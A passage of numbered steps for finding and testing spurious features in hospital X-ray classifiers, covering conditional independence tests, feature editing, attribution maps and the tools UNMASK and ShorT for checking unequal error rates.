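3. List the suspected features with someone who knows how the hospitals produce their X-rays. Run conditional independence tests on the stored predictions and correct for the number of features.
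4. For each feature that the tests flag, and for any strong suspect that they could not test, edit the feature in the images or collect data in which it no longer predicts the disease.
5. Search for unsuspected features with feature-level attacks, generated images and attribution maps. Treat the results as new suspects and take them back to steps 3 and 4, using images that played no part in the search. For text classifiers, UNMASK automates much of this process.
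6. If the suspect is an attribute such as age, which may be medically relevant, and the developers can afford to retrain the network many times, use ShorT to check whether it contributes to unequal error rates.
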